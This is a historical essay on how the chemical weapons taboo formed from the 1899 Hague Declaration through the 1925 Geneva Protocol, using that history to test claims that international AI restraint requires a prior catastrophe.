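# How the Chemical Weapons Taboo Formed, and Whether AI Restraint Needs a Comparable Shock

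## The chemical weapons taboo and the question it raises for AI

Chemical weapons are toxic chemicals used to kill, injure or disable people, together with the shells, bombs and sprayers that spread them. Almost every government has renounced them by joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out. Fernando Arias, the OPCW's head, counted 193 member countries in an article for the United Nations (2022). Bullets and explosives kill far more people, yet governments that accept them as ordinary tools of war treat the use of gas as a disgrace. *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (Price, 1995) set out to explain this difference and gave the prohibition the name that scholars still use.

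In the 1899 *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, governments meeting at The Hague promised not to fire projectiles whose sole object was to spread such gases. In 1915 German forces released chlorine near Ypres in Belgium, which Swissinfo's *A century of chemical warfare* describes as the start of large-scale chemical warfare. The Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) at a Glance* explains that the Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed the use of gas but not its possession. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments began to sign in 1993 and took effect in 1997, bans both.

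That sequence interests people who want international limits on artificial intelligence, because some of them doubt that governments will agree to any until something terrible happens. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told NDTV that the head of one AI company privately considers a "Chernobyl-scale disaster" the best case, since it would get governments to regulate. (Chernobyl is the Soviet nuclear plant where a reactor exploded in 1986.) *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, makes the milder claim that rapid progress may become possible only once inaction harms governments and companies too much. Gas is a good test of these views because governments banned it both before and after a catastrophe.

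### The weapons

The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* groups the agents by what they do to the body.

| Kind | Examples | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Choking agents | Chlorine, phosgene | Fluid fills the lungs and the victim in effect drowns |
| Blister agents | Sulfur mustard, lewisite | Burns and blisters on skin, eyes and airways; many casualties, few of them fatal |
| Blood agents | Hydrogen cyanide | The body's cells can no longer use oxygen |
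| Nerve agents | Sarin, VX | Nerve signals no longer switch off, which leads to seizures and paralysis |
| Riot control agents | CS tear gas, pepper spray | Short-lived irritation of eyes, throat and skin |

Police may use riot control agents, but the Convention forbids them as a method of warfare. Governments could not simply outlaw chlorine, because industry uses it in bulk. The Convention therefore relies on a general purpose criterion, which treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose.

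### Norm, law and taboo

A norm is a shared expectation about how states ought to behave, whether or not it is written into law. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) point out in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* that we recognise a breach of a norm by the disapproval it provokes, whereas a government that merely departs from its habits provokes surprise at most.

A law is a rule that governments have formally accepted, and it can exist without much of a norm behind it. Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that the delegates of 1899 accepted the ban on gas shells largely because they thought it insignificant. Norms can also spread without law, as women's suffrage did through much of the world before any international body had made a rule about it.

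A taboo is a norm so strong that people treat breaking it as shameful in itself, so violators deny what they did or make excuses for it. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald developed the idea for nuclear weapons. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005), she defines the taboo as the belief about using the weapon rather than the fact that nobody uses it, since sixty years without use could be luck. She adds that a taboo draws a bright line. A small nuclear bomb on an isolated battlefield might do less damage than a conventional air raid, but it would still cross the line, and nobody could be sure what would follow. When she wrote, no treaty explicitly outlawed the use of nuclear weapons, so the prohibition's force had to come from something other than law. Gas has been subject to both a law and a taboo for most of its history, which makes it harder to tell how much restraint each produced.

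### How scholars recognise a taboo

Nobody can observe a belief directly, but Finnemore and Sikkink note that norms prompt governments to justify their actions, and these justifications leave evidence. For example, the American government explained why it had to keep land mines in South Korea. It would not have needed to explain this without an emerging norm against mines.

Scholars of the gas taboo look first at whether armies left gas unused when it would have helped. An army that fears retaliation in kind, or has no use for gas, will hold back even without a taboo. Price and Tannenwald therefore point to wars in which one side did not use gas although its enemy could not reply in kind, including the Spanish Civil War, the Korean War and the French war in Algeria. They also cite the American campaign against Japanese troops in the tunnels and caves of the Pacific islands. The American general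 Alden Waitt judged gas "the most promising of all weapons" against cave defences (quoted in Price 2013, *The World's Red Line*).

This evidence is only suggestive, because restraint usually had several causes at once. Price accepts that fear of retaliation did most to stop Hitler from using gas on Allied armies and cities. But he and Tannenwald reply that this fear also needs explaining, since both sides in the Second World War risked retaliation when they bombed cities with incendiaries or sank merchant ships, and they did it anyway. If governments feared retaliation with gas more because they already saw it as a different kind of weapon, then the taboo helped make deterrence work. This argument persuasively explains why governments had a separate threshold for using gas, but it does not show that they would have held back without the threat of retaliation.

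Denial is another sign of the taboo. During its war with Iran in the 1980s, Iraq did not admit to using gas until the last year of fighting, and even then its leaders professed support for the general ban. German officials in 1915 felt no need to deny using gas and argued that it was no crueller than shattering soldiers with howitzers. In *The Thin Red Line*, a BackStory radio interview, Price makes the comparison directly, saying that people once claimed quite openly that gas was humane, but no government now offers that defence. Iraq probably lied to avoid trouble, but there would have been no trouble to avoid unless other governments expected states not to use gas, and a norm is simply that kind of shared expectation.

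Scholars also look for a reaction out of proportion to the number of dead as evidence of a taboo. By the summer of 2013 the Syrian civil war had killed more than 100,000 people without prompting outside governments to act. Then a gas attack killed about 1,400, and within weeks the United States was threatening force. Price (2013), in *Taboo or not taboo*, does not think that dying from gas is necessarily worse than dying from other weapons, which makes the reaction stronger evidence of a taboo, since the death toll alone cannot explain it. But a taboo lasts only while somebody upholds it, and reactions to gas attacks have varied. Governments paid much less attention to Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s, and Price thinks that events in 2013 would have gone very differently had President Obama played down the Syrian attack as the Reagan administration had played down Iraq's.

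A violation does not by itself refute a taboo. Price looks at how the violator justifies the act and how others respond. Arias applied the same reasoning when he listed recent breaches in Iraq, Malaysia, Russia, Syria and the United Kingdom and still called the taboo "solid and universal". His position as head of the OPCW left him little room to say otherwise. The principle is also open to abuse, since someone could interpret any number of gas attacks as proof that the norm is healthy, so it needs a limit. If a government used gas and openly defended doing so, and others did not object, that would be good evidence that the taboo had gone.

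### How a norm spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into emergence, cascade and internalization. During emergence, campaigners called norm entrepreneurs try to win over governments. One was Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who witnessed the battle of Solferino in 1859. He later helped found the Red Cross and promoted the first Geneva Convention, under which armies treat the wounded and their medics as neutral. Norm entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from and persuasive language. Opponents of "female circumcision" made little progress until they renamed the practice mutilation and campaigned against it as violence against women.

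Norms can be very slow to emerge. Finnemore and Sikkink count eighty-two years for women's suffrage, from the Seneca Falls Conference in the United States in 1848 to 1930, by which time twenty states had adopted it. About forty-eight more adopted it over the next twenty years. They put the tipping point at roughly a third of all states, and they find the same fraction in the campaign against land mines. About 60 governments supported a ban in May 1997, and 124 had accepted the Ottawa treaty by that December. They offer the fraction as a tentative hypothesis and admit that nobody has a theory of why norms tip. It also matters which states join. A ban on mines needed the support of some countries that made them, and Britain and France backed it in mid-1997, though the norm later spread without the United States.

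A norm cascade follows the tipping point. Governments adopt the norm even when nobody at home is demanding it, because they want to look legitimate and belong, and because leaders like to be well thought of. In the last stage, internalization, which many norms never reach, people stop debating the norm, as few now debate whether medics deserve protection in war.

Wars and depressions can discredit old ideas and send governments looking for new ones, but Finnemore and Sikkink treat such disasters as only one favourable condition among several. Another condition is a link to an older rule. Price found such a link for gas in the much older ban on poison, which delegates at the Hague conferences renewed without real discussion.

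Gas fits the model badly in one respect. People usually recoil from a weapon after seeing it, and Price mentions the crossbow, early firearms and the submarine as examples. But governments prohibited gas shells before anyone had them, so campaigners had no victims to point to.

### Three meanings of "restraint needs a shock"

The 1899 promise was an anticipatory ban, which is a prohibition that governments agree to before anyone has used a weapon or technology, or before it has done serious harm. Legal scholars call this *ex ante* regulation. A shock is an event whose harm is so visible that it changes what the public or governments will accept. Campaigners can sometimes create a similar effect without a disaster, called a constructed shock, usually by likening a new technology to one that people already condemn. People who debate AI also use "warning shot" to mean an incident serious enough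 to reveal a larger danger but small enough to recover from.

AI restraint is an international commitment not to build, train, deploy or use certain AI systems, or to do so only under agreed limits. Examples would include a ban on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action, and a treaty limit on how powerful a model anyone may train.

People who say that such restraint needs a shock may be making any of three claims. Each needs its own test, first against the history of gas from 1899 to 2026 and then against the history of other technologies, because evidence that refutes one claim may not refute the others.

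One view is that governments reach no agreement until a disaster has happened. Noema's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, again citing Russell, attributes to an AI chief executive the prediction that governments will not step in before a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl. Taken strictly, the claim is false, since governments did agree in 1899. Chatham House makes the weaker claim that lasting regimes "rarely" come from foresight alone, which is worth debating. Much depends on whether 1899 is a fair counterexample. If governments can agree in advance only to give up things they think they will never want, the precedent offers little hope of limiting a technology on which companies are already spending fortunes.

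Another claim is that agreements reached without a disaster do not hold. The 1899 Hague Declaration supports this in one sense, because armies broke its ban on gas within sixteen years. But Price and Tannenwald argue that diplomats after the First World War could agree to prohibit gas only because they believed they were restating an existing rule, and that without the declaration they would probably have failed. An agreement can therefore be violated and still give later negotiators something to build on. An early AI treaty might also fail to prevent a violation but help later negotiators, and whether that would be worth having depends on how bad the violation was.

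The last claim is that a disaster is enough to produce an agreement. People who would rather wait for a crisis than negotiate now have to believe something like this. Chatham House does not. It argues that a crisis speeds up the use of existing legal mandates and international forums but rarely creates them from scratch. Its own example supports this. Chatham House credits Chernobyl with catalysing international norms on nuclear safety, but by 1986 the International Atomic Energy Agency had already been at work for almost thirty years.

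The claim that disasters change governments' minds is also the easiest to confirm by mistake, because anyone who looks only at events that did so will find support for it. A fair test has to select disasters by the harm they did, including the ones after which governments agreed on nothing.

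## 1899 to 1918: poison gas is banned in advance, then used on a mass scale

The ban on gas shells was what remained of a much larger Russian plan. Russia had asked governments at The Hague in 1899 to give up new firearms, new explosives and any gunpowder stronger than what they already had, and the great powers refused nearly all of it. *The Peace Conference at the Hague* (Holls, 1900), an account by a member of the American delegation, shows that Russia was the only great power to vote for renouncing automatic muskets, although no army had adopted them yet. In the naval committee, Russia's Captain Scheine failed to win limits on the size of guns. He then dropped the proposed ban on new explosives and proposed instead that governments renounce shells that spread harmful gas.

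### What the Declaration covered

The promise in the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* is one sentence long and narrowly worded. The parties agreed not to use gas shells, but they could still design, make and store them. The promise also covered only "projectiles", so it did not apply to gas released from open cylinders. This gap was probably unintended, since the proposal came out of a discussion of what navies might fire from their guns.

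The words "sole object" addressed a technical complaint. According to Hull (1908), in *The Two Hague Conferences*, Count Soltyk of Austria-Hungary objected that every explosive gives off some harmful gas, and Scheine replied that he meant only shells designed to spread it. Davis, in *Rules of War on Land*, a memorandum for the American delegates to the second Hague conference in 1907, gives an example of a shell that this wording kept legal. A shell filled with picric acid, a common explosive, would poison people if it went off in a small closed room, but in the open air the fumes scatter at once. The wording also left a gap, because a shell that threw out both gas and steel fragments had two objects, and German commentators later argued that the ban did not cover it. The delegates also did not settle whether "deleterious" covered gases that irritate people without killing them.

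The Declaration applied only in a war between parties, and it lapsed as soon as a non-party joined either side, so no government had to fight under a rule its enemy did not accept. Price and Tannenwald also see this limit as marking out a club of states that considered themselves civilised, since the promise gave no protection to peoples outside it. Any party could withdraw on a year's notice, and the text provided for no inspections or penalties.

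The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of projectiles*, lists ratifications by Germany, Austria-Hungary, France, Russia and Belgium in September 1900, and Britain joined in August 1907. The Declaration therefore bound the governments whose armies faced each other in Belgium in April 1915. The United States never joined, so on a plain reading the Declaration stopped binding anyone in the First World War when the Americans entered it in April 1917.

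### Mahan's objection, and why the others signed

Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, the American naval delegate, cast the only vote against the proposal in committee. According to Holls, he argued that nobody had yet built and properly tested a gas shell, so the delegates could not know whether it would disable enemies quickly or merely add to their suffering. He said people had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel and treacherous too, yet armed forces now used both without scruple. He also thought it illogical to be "tender about asphyxiating men with gas" when a torpedo could drown four or five hundred sailors at midnight. He concluded that people would be able to vote intelligently on a gas shell once somebody had made one.

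Andrew White, who led the American delegation, was not convinced by Mahan. He wrote in his diary that he saw force in the reply that gas bombs might kill women and children in towns, whereas torpedoes struck only naval and military targets. But he did not think a layman could overrule the leading military and naval experts. The American Secretary of State had also told the delegation to be wary of restraining inventors, and doubted, correctly, that such an agreement would hold against the temptations of wartime. Mahan's advice to wait proved to have a weakness too, because by the time anyone had a gas weapon that worked, the governments that might have voted on it were at war with one another.

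The delegates who voted for the ban gave humanitarian reasons. They compared gas to poisoning an enemy's drinking water, expected it to kill many civilians in a besieged city, and thought suffocation crueller than death from a bullet. One argument was that armies should put enemies out of the battle "but not out of this world". According to Zanders (2025), *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, the German delegate, however, thought chemicals might make war more humane, although he did not block the declaration.

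These reasons were probably sincere, but the voting suggests that they prevailed because the ban required governments to give up so little. Six governments supported it in committee only on condition that everybody did, and Britain withheld its signature when the Americans refused. Delegates rejected limits on muskets, powders and explosives, which they expected to want. They condemned expanding bullets by twenty votes to two, but one of the votes against came from Britain, which made the bullets and wanted to keep them. This supports Price and Tannenwald's view that the delegates expected little of the ban.

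Experts still held this view in 1907. Davis could find no government that had even investigated gas shells, and he thought the 1899 conference had "erred" in making rules about weapons that did not exist. He recommended that the Americans support repeal if the subject came up, but did not think it important enough for them to raise. He believed inventors were improving existing weapons rather than discovering new ones. Jurists of the time explained the older ban on poison as a rule against poisoning wells, food and weapons, and hardly any of them discussed gas.

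### From tear gas to chlorine

Armies tried gas within weeks of the outbreak of war, with little effect. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Poison Gas in World War I* (2013) reports that all the great powers had limited stocks of chemical weapons in 1914, which is hard to reconcile with what Davis had found seven years earlier. In August 1914, French soldiers fired tear-gas rifle grenades, which 1914-1918-online's encyclopedia article *Gas Warfare* describes as extremely ineffective. In October the Germans fired shells of an irritant powder at Neuve-Chapelle in France, and in January 1915 they fired tear-gas shells at the Russians at Bolimów, west of Warsaw, where the cold kept the chemical from turning to vapour.

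These failures make it hard to credit the Declaration for the lack of serious gas attacks before April 1915. The armies had already tried irritants, whose legal status was doubtful, and found that they did not work.

After the front in France and Belgium settled into trench warfare, General Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the German General Staff, wanted chemicals that would disable men permanently. Fritz Haber, the chemist whose research had made it possible to produce ammonia from the air for fertiliser and explosives, proposed chlorine because it is heavier than air and sinks into trenches. He would have preferred to fire it in shells, but the army was short of them, so he agreed to release it from steel cylinders and let the wind carry it. Cylinders fell outside the wording of the 1899 ban, which covered only "projectiles", but the army used them because it lacked shells, not out of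 legal caution.

Many German officers disliked the idea of using gas, and Falkenhayn had doubts. In January 1915 the army abandoned a trial near Cologne because the gas was too dangerous, and the High Command decided to test it on the enemy instead. It found two willing generals in Flanders. One of them, Berthold von Deimling, later wrote that war was self-defence and knew no rules.

### Ypres, 22 April 1915

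German gas troops, posing as disinfection crews, dug in more than 5,700 cylinders along about six kilometres of front near the village of Langemarck, north of Ypres. Seven attempts failed because of the wind. On 22 April 1915, at about 6 p.m. German time, the wind blew towards the Allied lines, and the troops released roughly 150 tonnes of chlorine. The defenders, many of them French and Algerian soldiers with no protection, panicked. The Germans captured 60 guns and a large stretch of ground, but the High Command had expected little from the gas and had too few reserves ready to go further.

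One common estimate is about 1,000 dead and 5,000 injured, and another puts the injured at 4,000. ChemistryViews reports that 170 metric tons of gas killed more than 1,100 people and injured 7,000. Nobody could count carefully, because the survivors fled and the Germans overran the ground where many of the dead must have lain. The estimates of the injured differ most, perhaps because armies had no settled rule for how ill a man had to be to count as gassed. Even by the lowest estimates, this was by far the most harmful gas attack up to then.

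### Germany's defences

Historians have found no document that explains exactly why the army decided to use gas. The justifications came afterwards and differed widely.

One German justification was that the French had used gas first, which made Ypres a reprisal. The historical evidence for this is weak, since the Germans were looking for a way to break the deadlock and had been testing irritants for months. But the law of reprisal only excuses acts that would otherwise be illegal, so anyone who used this defense accepted that the rule against gas was valid.

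A second defence rested on the wording of the 1899 Declaration. Zanders points out that it was too narrow to cover what the Germans did, because they had not used projectiles. Haber told a parliamentary committee in 1923 that Falkenhayn had apparently examined the legal question himself and was certain that his orders broke no law. Falkenhayn had a case under the letter of the Declaration, but a weaker one under the separate Hague rule against poison, which did not mention projectiles. Lawyers disagreed about that rule too. Antoine Pillet, a French law professor with no reason to favour Germany, wrote in 1918 that it covered only liquid and solid poisons.

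Other Germans rejected the idea that law could bind an army in need. In a 1902 handbook, the German General Staff taught officers that a state at war could use any means that helped it win, subject only to custom, and warned them against exaggerated humanitarian views.

The claim that gas was no crueller than shells also challenged the basic reason for the ban. Mahan had made nearly the same argument in 1899 to explain why the United States would not sign, whereas the Germans used it to excuse their use of gas after signing. Haber took it further in 1923, telling the committee there was no pleasanter way to die than by breathing hydrogen cyanide.

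Germany's defenders thus sometimes argued over what the ban meant and sometimes dismissed it as a mistake that could be ignored. In 1915 there was a law against gas shells and a norm that some officers felt strongly, but there was not yet a taboo.

The reaction abroad fits this too. Sir John French, the British commander, condemned the attack as a breach of the Hague agreement, and the war minister, Lord Kitchener, protested in the House of Lords. Neutral governments did not protest, and no official French protest has been found. Governments denounced the invasion of neutral Belgium much more loudly.

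### Retaliation and the race for new agents

The British government debated whether it could justify replying in kind, but it had already set up a committee on chemical weapons in May 1915. In September British soldiers used Haber's method at Loos, in northern France, releasing chlorine from cylinders. France hardly debated the law, and its government concentrated on catching up.

On the Western Front the wind usually blew towards the German lines, which made cylinders a poor weapon for Germany in particular, so Haber went back to shells. The other armies did the same. 1914-1918-online estimates that artillery and mortars delivered most of the gas of the war. In 1916 the British added the Livens projector, a simple device that could cover a target in a dense cloud of gas. The loophole about cylinders therefore mattered for only a few months. After that, armies on both sides kept firing the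 gas shells that their governments had renounced. A better-drafted Declaration would have deprived Germany of one excuse in 1915, but it is hard to believe that it would have changed the course of the war.

Each side's defences drove the other side's chemists on:

- Germany began issuing masks with filters in September 1915 and had equipped its whole Western Front by the end of January 1916. The British had hoods ready in time for the first German attack with phosgene, in December 1915.
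- A good filter stops phosgene, as it does chlorine. Chemists responded with mixtures meant to get through the filters, and the mask makers had to keep updating them.
- In July 1917 the Germans introduced mustard gas, which made masks much less useful because it also attacks the skin. It could injure soldiers who touched contaminated ground days later.

The race also created organisations with an interest in continuing it. Haber's institute in Berlin had worked on basic chemistry before the war, but by late 1917 the army ran it and it employed about 1,500 people. The Kaiser promoted Haber from staff sergeant to captain after Ypres. Britain opened a testing ground at Porton Down in March 1916, and France concentrated its gas research in laboratories around Paris.

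### How many people gas harmed

1914-1918-online gives gas casualties, dead and wounded combined, only for the four countries with reliable records: 186,000 for Britain, 130,000 for France, 107,000 for Germany and 73,000 for the United States, or 496,000 in total. Jones's figure of half a million victims in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War* is close to that sum. The other common estimate, 1.3 million casualties and about 90,000 deaths, includes the remaining armies, above all the Russian army, whose records are much poorer. The two totals therefore don't really conflict, but the larger one is partly guesswork.

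Gas killed a small share of the people it injured. The Trench, a website that Zanders runs, cites official British figures of 180,983 men gassed and 6,062 killed, or 3.3 per cent. It also quotes a 1935 American article which reported that 2 per cent of American gas casualties died, compared with 24 per cent of those wounded by shrapnel or bullets. On the larger estimate for the whole war, about 7 per cent of gas casualties died. Patton (2026), in *The Chemistry of World War I Gas*, attributes less than 1 per cent of all the war's deaths to gas.

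Protection explains much of the variation in death rates among gas casualties. At Ypres, where the defenders had no masks, between one in seven and one in five casualties died. The Russians, who were short of masks throughout the war, probably suffered more than half of all gas deaths. The spread of mustard gas, which seldom kills, also lowered the average death rate.

People who defended gas after the war quoted these percentages to show that it was humane. The figures do refute the idea that gas was unusually deadly, but they probably understate the harm it did. Men who died in the open before a doctor saw them may not have been counted as gas deaths, and after the war doctors still disputed the long-term damage to survivors, some of whom lived with blindness, scarred lungs or lasting mental injury. The percentages also leave out much of what made gas useful to armies. Patton stresses the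 fear it spread and the number of people needed to care for the injured, effects an army could value even if gas killed few people.

### The Red Cross appeal

The gas attack at Ypres in April 1915 made governments more willing to use gas themselves. A minister who proposed lethal gas could now call it retaliation, and no longer had to explain why his country should be the first to break the 1899 ban.

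Wartime censorship also weakened the public reaction, because many people who might have been horrified knew little about what their own side was doing. The London *Times* reported on German gas several times, but four leading Austro-Hungarian newspapers did not report their own army's first gas attack. They celebrated the victory on the Isonzo river in October 1917 without mentioning the gas that had helped to win it. They also did not report the first British and French gas releases, perhaps to avoid frightening soldiers and their families.

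On 6 February 1918 the International Committee of the Red Cross appealed to the warring governments to give up gas. It called the weapon a violation of international law, warned that its use would keep escalating, and proposed a new treaty to return them to the Hague rules. The Allied governments replied that they were using gas only in reprisal. Germany had made the same excuse, and by making it both sides conceded that the rule existed. In June Austria-Hungary used gas in its last big offensive against Italy, on the Piave river, and armies went on using it until the armistice in November.

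Horror alone could not stop gas warfare. A government that gave up gas unilaterally would have left its soldiers unable to reply in kind, and neither side trusted the other enough to stop together. Masks had also made gas bearable for the armies that had them. And the Declaration set up no body to investigate breaches or arrange a return to the rule.

Governments had banned poison gas in advance but used it anyway, and they kept using it through three and a half years of seeing what it did to people. This is evidence against the view that a disaster is enough to produce restraint. Defenders of that view can fairly answer that governments can hardly negotiate in the middle of a war, and that the effect of the shock could be properly judged only once peace came.

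## 1919 to 1930: from public revulsion to the Geneva Protocol

The armies that had used gas kept their chemical programmes after the armistice of November 1918, and governments took almost seven years to sign a general prohibition. Writers usually attribute that prohibition to the horror of the trenches, which Zanders thinks they overstate. He argues that by 1918 soldiers at the front had come to see gas as one nuisance among many, like rain, rats and sniping, and that peace movements mostly protested against war as a whole.

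### The case for gas as a humane weapon

Some people said openly that gas was kinder than other weapons, and several of them had careers that depended on it. One was General Amos Fries, head of the American army's Chemical Warfare Service, who gathered a group of former gas officers in September 1919 to run a publicity campaign. *As Is Proper in Republican Form of Government* (Faith, 2010) follows that campaign through the 1920s. Fries proposed measuring a weapon's humanity by the share of its casualties who died. Gas had killed fewer than 2 per cent of the American soldiers it injured, so by this measure it was the most humane weapon in history.

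Faith notes that British officers who questioned German prisoners in 1917 learned of cases in which a quarter or more of the gassed men had died. A summary of their findings, dated February 1918, carries Fries's name, so he had probably seen much higher estimates before he began his campaign.

The Service also looked for peacetime uses for its chemicals. It had some success with insecticides but none with a poisonous paint to keep barnacles off boats. In May 1924 it put President Calvin Coolidge in a sealed chamber with a little chlorine to treat his cold, and it later treated 23 senators and 146 members of the House of Representatives. Researchers at the University of Minnesota then found that patients recovered at the same speed whether or not they had breathed chlorine.

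The British biochemist J. B. S. Haldane, who had fought in the war, made a more careful argument in *Callinicus* (Haldane, 1925). His case for gas warfare rested on mustard gas, which by his figures caused 150,000 casualties in the British army, of whom fewer than 4,000 died and about 700 became permanently unfit. Shells, he wrote, killed one man for every three they put out of action. But he thought it exceedingly cruel to release chlorine or phosgene from cylinders, and estimated that these clouds had killed at least a quarter of the poorly protected British soldiers they injured.

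Haldane also tried to answer the fear that aircraft would gas whole cities. Over a few nights in March 1918, German guns had fired 150,000 mustard gas shells into an area near Cambrai, in northern France, about as large as central London. They caused 4,500 casualties, fifty of them fatal. Haldane estimated that the same number of explosive shells would damage nearly every house in central London and kill tens of thousands of people. He assumed that Londoners would have gas masks, which they did not, but he thought explosives would probably do more harm even if people had no masks.

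Haldane admitted that a biochemist would gain importance if gas warfare returned. A more serious problem is that the humane argument treats gas as a substitute for shells. In the future offensive he imagined, tanks advance over ground soaked in mustard gas behind "the usual barrage of high explosive shells", so the defenders would suffer both. He expected gas to shorten wars enough to save lives overall, but nobody could check this. His measure also leaves out nonfatal suffering. He described arsenic smokes that drove some soldiers temporarily mad and others to attempt suicide, although most recovered within two days.

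In 1926 Senator David Reed of Pennsylvania used the same reasoning against the Geneva Protocol. Price and Tannenwald quote his complaint that it would stop Americans using gas "against the next savage race with which we find ourselves in war". Americans, he argued, would have to stab or shoot people they could have blinded for an hour and disarmed. Reed was imagining an enemy without gas. According to Zanders, other defenders of gas also pointed to its success in colonial campaigns, and seldom mentioned that the people under attack could not respond in kind and had little protection.

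A general, a well-known scientist and a senator could thus all defend gas in public. They had opponents, but their position was still respectable, which suggests that gas was not yet taboo in the 1920s.

### What the public thought

Faith concludes that most Americans wanted no more gas warfare. He cites soldiers' letters and memoirs, and the campaigns of peace, labour, women's and religious groups. General Peyton March, the army's chief of staff, called gas warfare savage and barbarous. In 1922 a veteran, Major A. Reid Moir, answered the claim that gas was humane by describing in the *New York Times* how men coughed up their lives in convulsions. Opinion polls did not yet exist, so nobody can check whether most Americans agreed. But Fries persuaded Congress to keep his Service and still failed to make people like gas after years of publicity, which is good evidence for Faith's conclusion.

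Even officials who accepted gas on the battlefield were uneasy about it elsewhere. In 1919 the War Department forbade the Chemical Warfare Service to supply the police with any chemical weapon. That autumn it let troops carry tear gas grenades to a steel strike in Gary, Indiana, then made them hand the grenades in. In Britain, The Spectator's *Chemical Warfare* (1925), a review of Haldane's book, called it "gruesome".

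Soldiers may have grown used to gas at the front while civilians at home came to loathe it, so this evidence does not really contradict Zanders. But it suggests that public revulsion was widespread without being very urgent. Few people organised against gas in particular, and governments could have ignored them. The revulsion had an effect when politicians who already wanted a ban used it.

### Versailles, 1919

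The first legal step after the war applied only to Germany. Article 171 of the Treaty of Versailles forbade the country to make or import "asphyxiating, poisonous and other gases", because the treaty treated their use as already prohibited. Article 172 gave Germany three months to tell the victors which explosives and poisons it had used or prepared for use in the war, and how it made them.

The victors kept their own gas, and some of them had aims beyond security. According to Zanders, Britain wanted German firms to hand over all the chemical processes behind their war production. President Woodrow Wilson thought this was an attempt to seize trade secrets and resisted it, although American chemical firms lobbied him to agree. The negotiators also dropped a British demand to inspect German plants. Articles 171 and 172 of the Treaty of Versailles were nevertheless the first to forbid a country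 to make gas.

The same treaty set up the League of Nations and presented German disarmament as a step towards arms limits for all countries. This made it awkward for the victors to keep gas off the League's agenda, though they tried. When Britain raised the subject in 1920, the League's military advisers replied that gas was cruel but no crueller than other common methods of warfare, provided that armies used it only on combatants. Many delegates also thought that the League should abolish war rather than waste effort writing better rules for it.

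### Washington, 1921–22

The United States, which had stayed out of the League, invited the main naval powers to Washington in November 1921 to discuss limits on armaments. A subcommittee of experts from America, Britain, France, Italy and Japan considered gas. It reported on 6 January 1922 that the only practicable limit was to forbid gas attacks on cities and other large concentrations of civilians, as with high explosives, which would have left armies and navies free to use gas on each other.

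The experts argued that no country would dare to give up a weapon that an unscrupulous enemy might then use on unprepared troops. Nobody could supervise research, they said, and industry needed many of the same chemicals in peacetime. They also revived an objection from 1899, that ordinary explosives give off poisonous fumes. In the first battle each side would find men harmed by fumes, suspect the other of using gas, and have an excuse to use it itself. The American, British and French members, who knew gas best, were the most certain that it was a weapon like any other.

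Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, chaired the conference and overruled his own experts by reading out a statement from an advisory committee. President Warren Harding had chosen the committee's members to represent prominent American organisations and to link the conference with the public. The committee wanted governments to abolish chemical warfare as "abhorrent to civilization" and to class it with poisoning wells and spreading disease. The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol* adds that the navy's General Board also recommended a ban, because it feared gas would become efficient enough to endanger civilisation.

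The advisory committee was not a neutral sample of opinion, since Harding had picked it. One of its members later said that the delegation had relied little on its advice. Hughes probably used the statement because it agreed with him. Even so, he needed an answer to the experts, and a claim to speak for the country was probably stronger than an opposing technical report would have been.

Elihu Root, a former Secretary of State, then presented a resolution that prohibited all use of gas in war between the parties. The other delegations accepted it with small changes, and it became Article V of a treaty that they signed on 6 February 1922. Price and Tannenwald note that Hughes would have settled for the ordinary limits if anyone had resisted strongly. Root admitted that governments might break such a rule under the stress of war, but he expected world opinion to punish them severely. *Ban on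 War Gas Opposed*, a newspaper report from that March, quotes an expert who thought the ban was impossible to enforce and would help only belligerents acting in bad faith.

The treaty never took effect because France objected to its rules on submarines, not its article on gas, and did not ratify it. Without France, the United States could not invite other countries to join. Five Central American states copied the gas article into their own convention, which took effect in November 1924.

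### Geneva, 1925

The Geneva Protocol came out of a conference on the arms trade. A treaty signed in 1919 to control that trade had lapsed because the United States would not ratify it. The League of Nations tried again in May 1925, and this time the United States took part. The chief American delegate, Congressman Theodore Burton, proposed that the new treaty also forbid the export of poison gas.

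The delegates could not find a way to ban the export of gas. Many of the chemicals that armies used also had ordinary industrial uses. Countries without a chemical industry complained that an export ban would leave them helpless against neighbours who could make their own gas. The draft treaty let governments license the export of weapons only if international law did not prohibit their use, so the lawyers had to decide whether gas was already illegal, and they could not agree. Hungary's delegate thought Versailles had settled the matter. General de Marinis of Italy said international law contained no such prohibition. By 27 May the military committee had concluded that a ban on trade would achieve little without a ban on use, and that the delegates had no instructions to agree to one. It recommended holding a special conference later.

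On 5 June the Swiss delegate, Colonel Lohner, asked the conference to go further and recognise that gas warfare was already illegal. Burton used the opening to argue that the more than forty governments present could adopt the article from Washington and open it to every country. He added that President Coolidge was ready to call a conference of his own if this one failed to act. Almost every delegate who spoke supported the idea.

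Three days later the Polish general Kazimierz Sosnkowski noticed that the draft omitted germ warfare, which Poland had asked to include from the start. He warned that germs were cheap to make in secret and would spread by themselves, and nobody objected to adding germ warfare to the draft. Poland had lived through epidemics of typhus, cholera and influenza, and it feared Soviet Russia, which had refused to attend.

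Delegates signed the one-page Protocol on 17 June 1925, and it took general effect in February 1928. The preamble describes gas warfare as "justly condemned by the general opinion of the civilised world" and already prohibited by treaties to which most powers belong. The parties accept this prohibition where other treaties do not already bind them, extend it to "bacteriological methods of warfare", and agree to be bound "as between themselves".

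The Geneva Protocol covers "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" but does not make clear whether "other" includes tear gas. The US War Department had already worried about this during the Washington negotiations. From January to July 1922 it stopped troops from using tear gas on rioters, until it received an assurance that the Washington treaty would not prevent this.

### A promise not to use gas first

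The Protocol regulated only the use of gas in war. Governments could still develop, make and store it, and the text included no means of verification. Like the 1899 Declaration, the Protocol applied only between parties.

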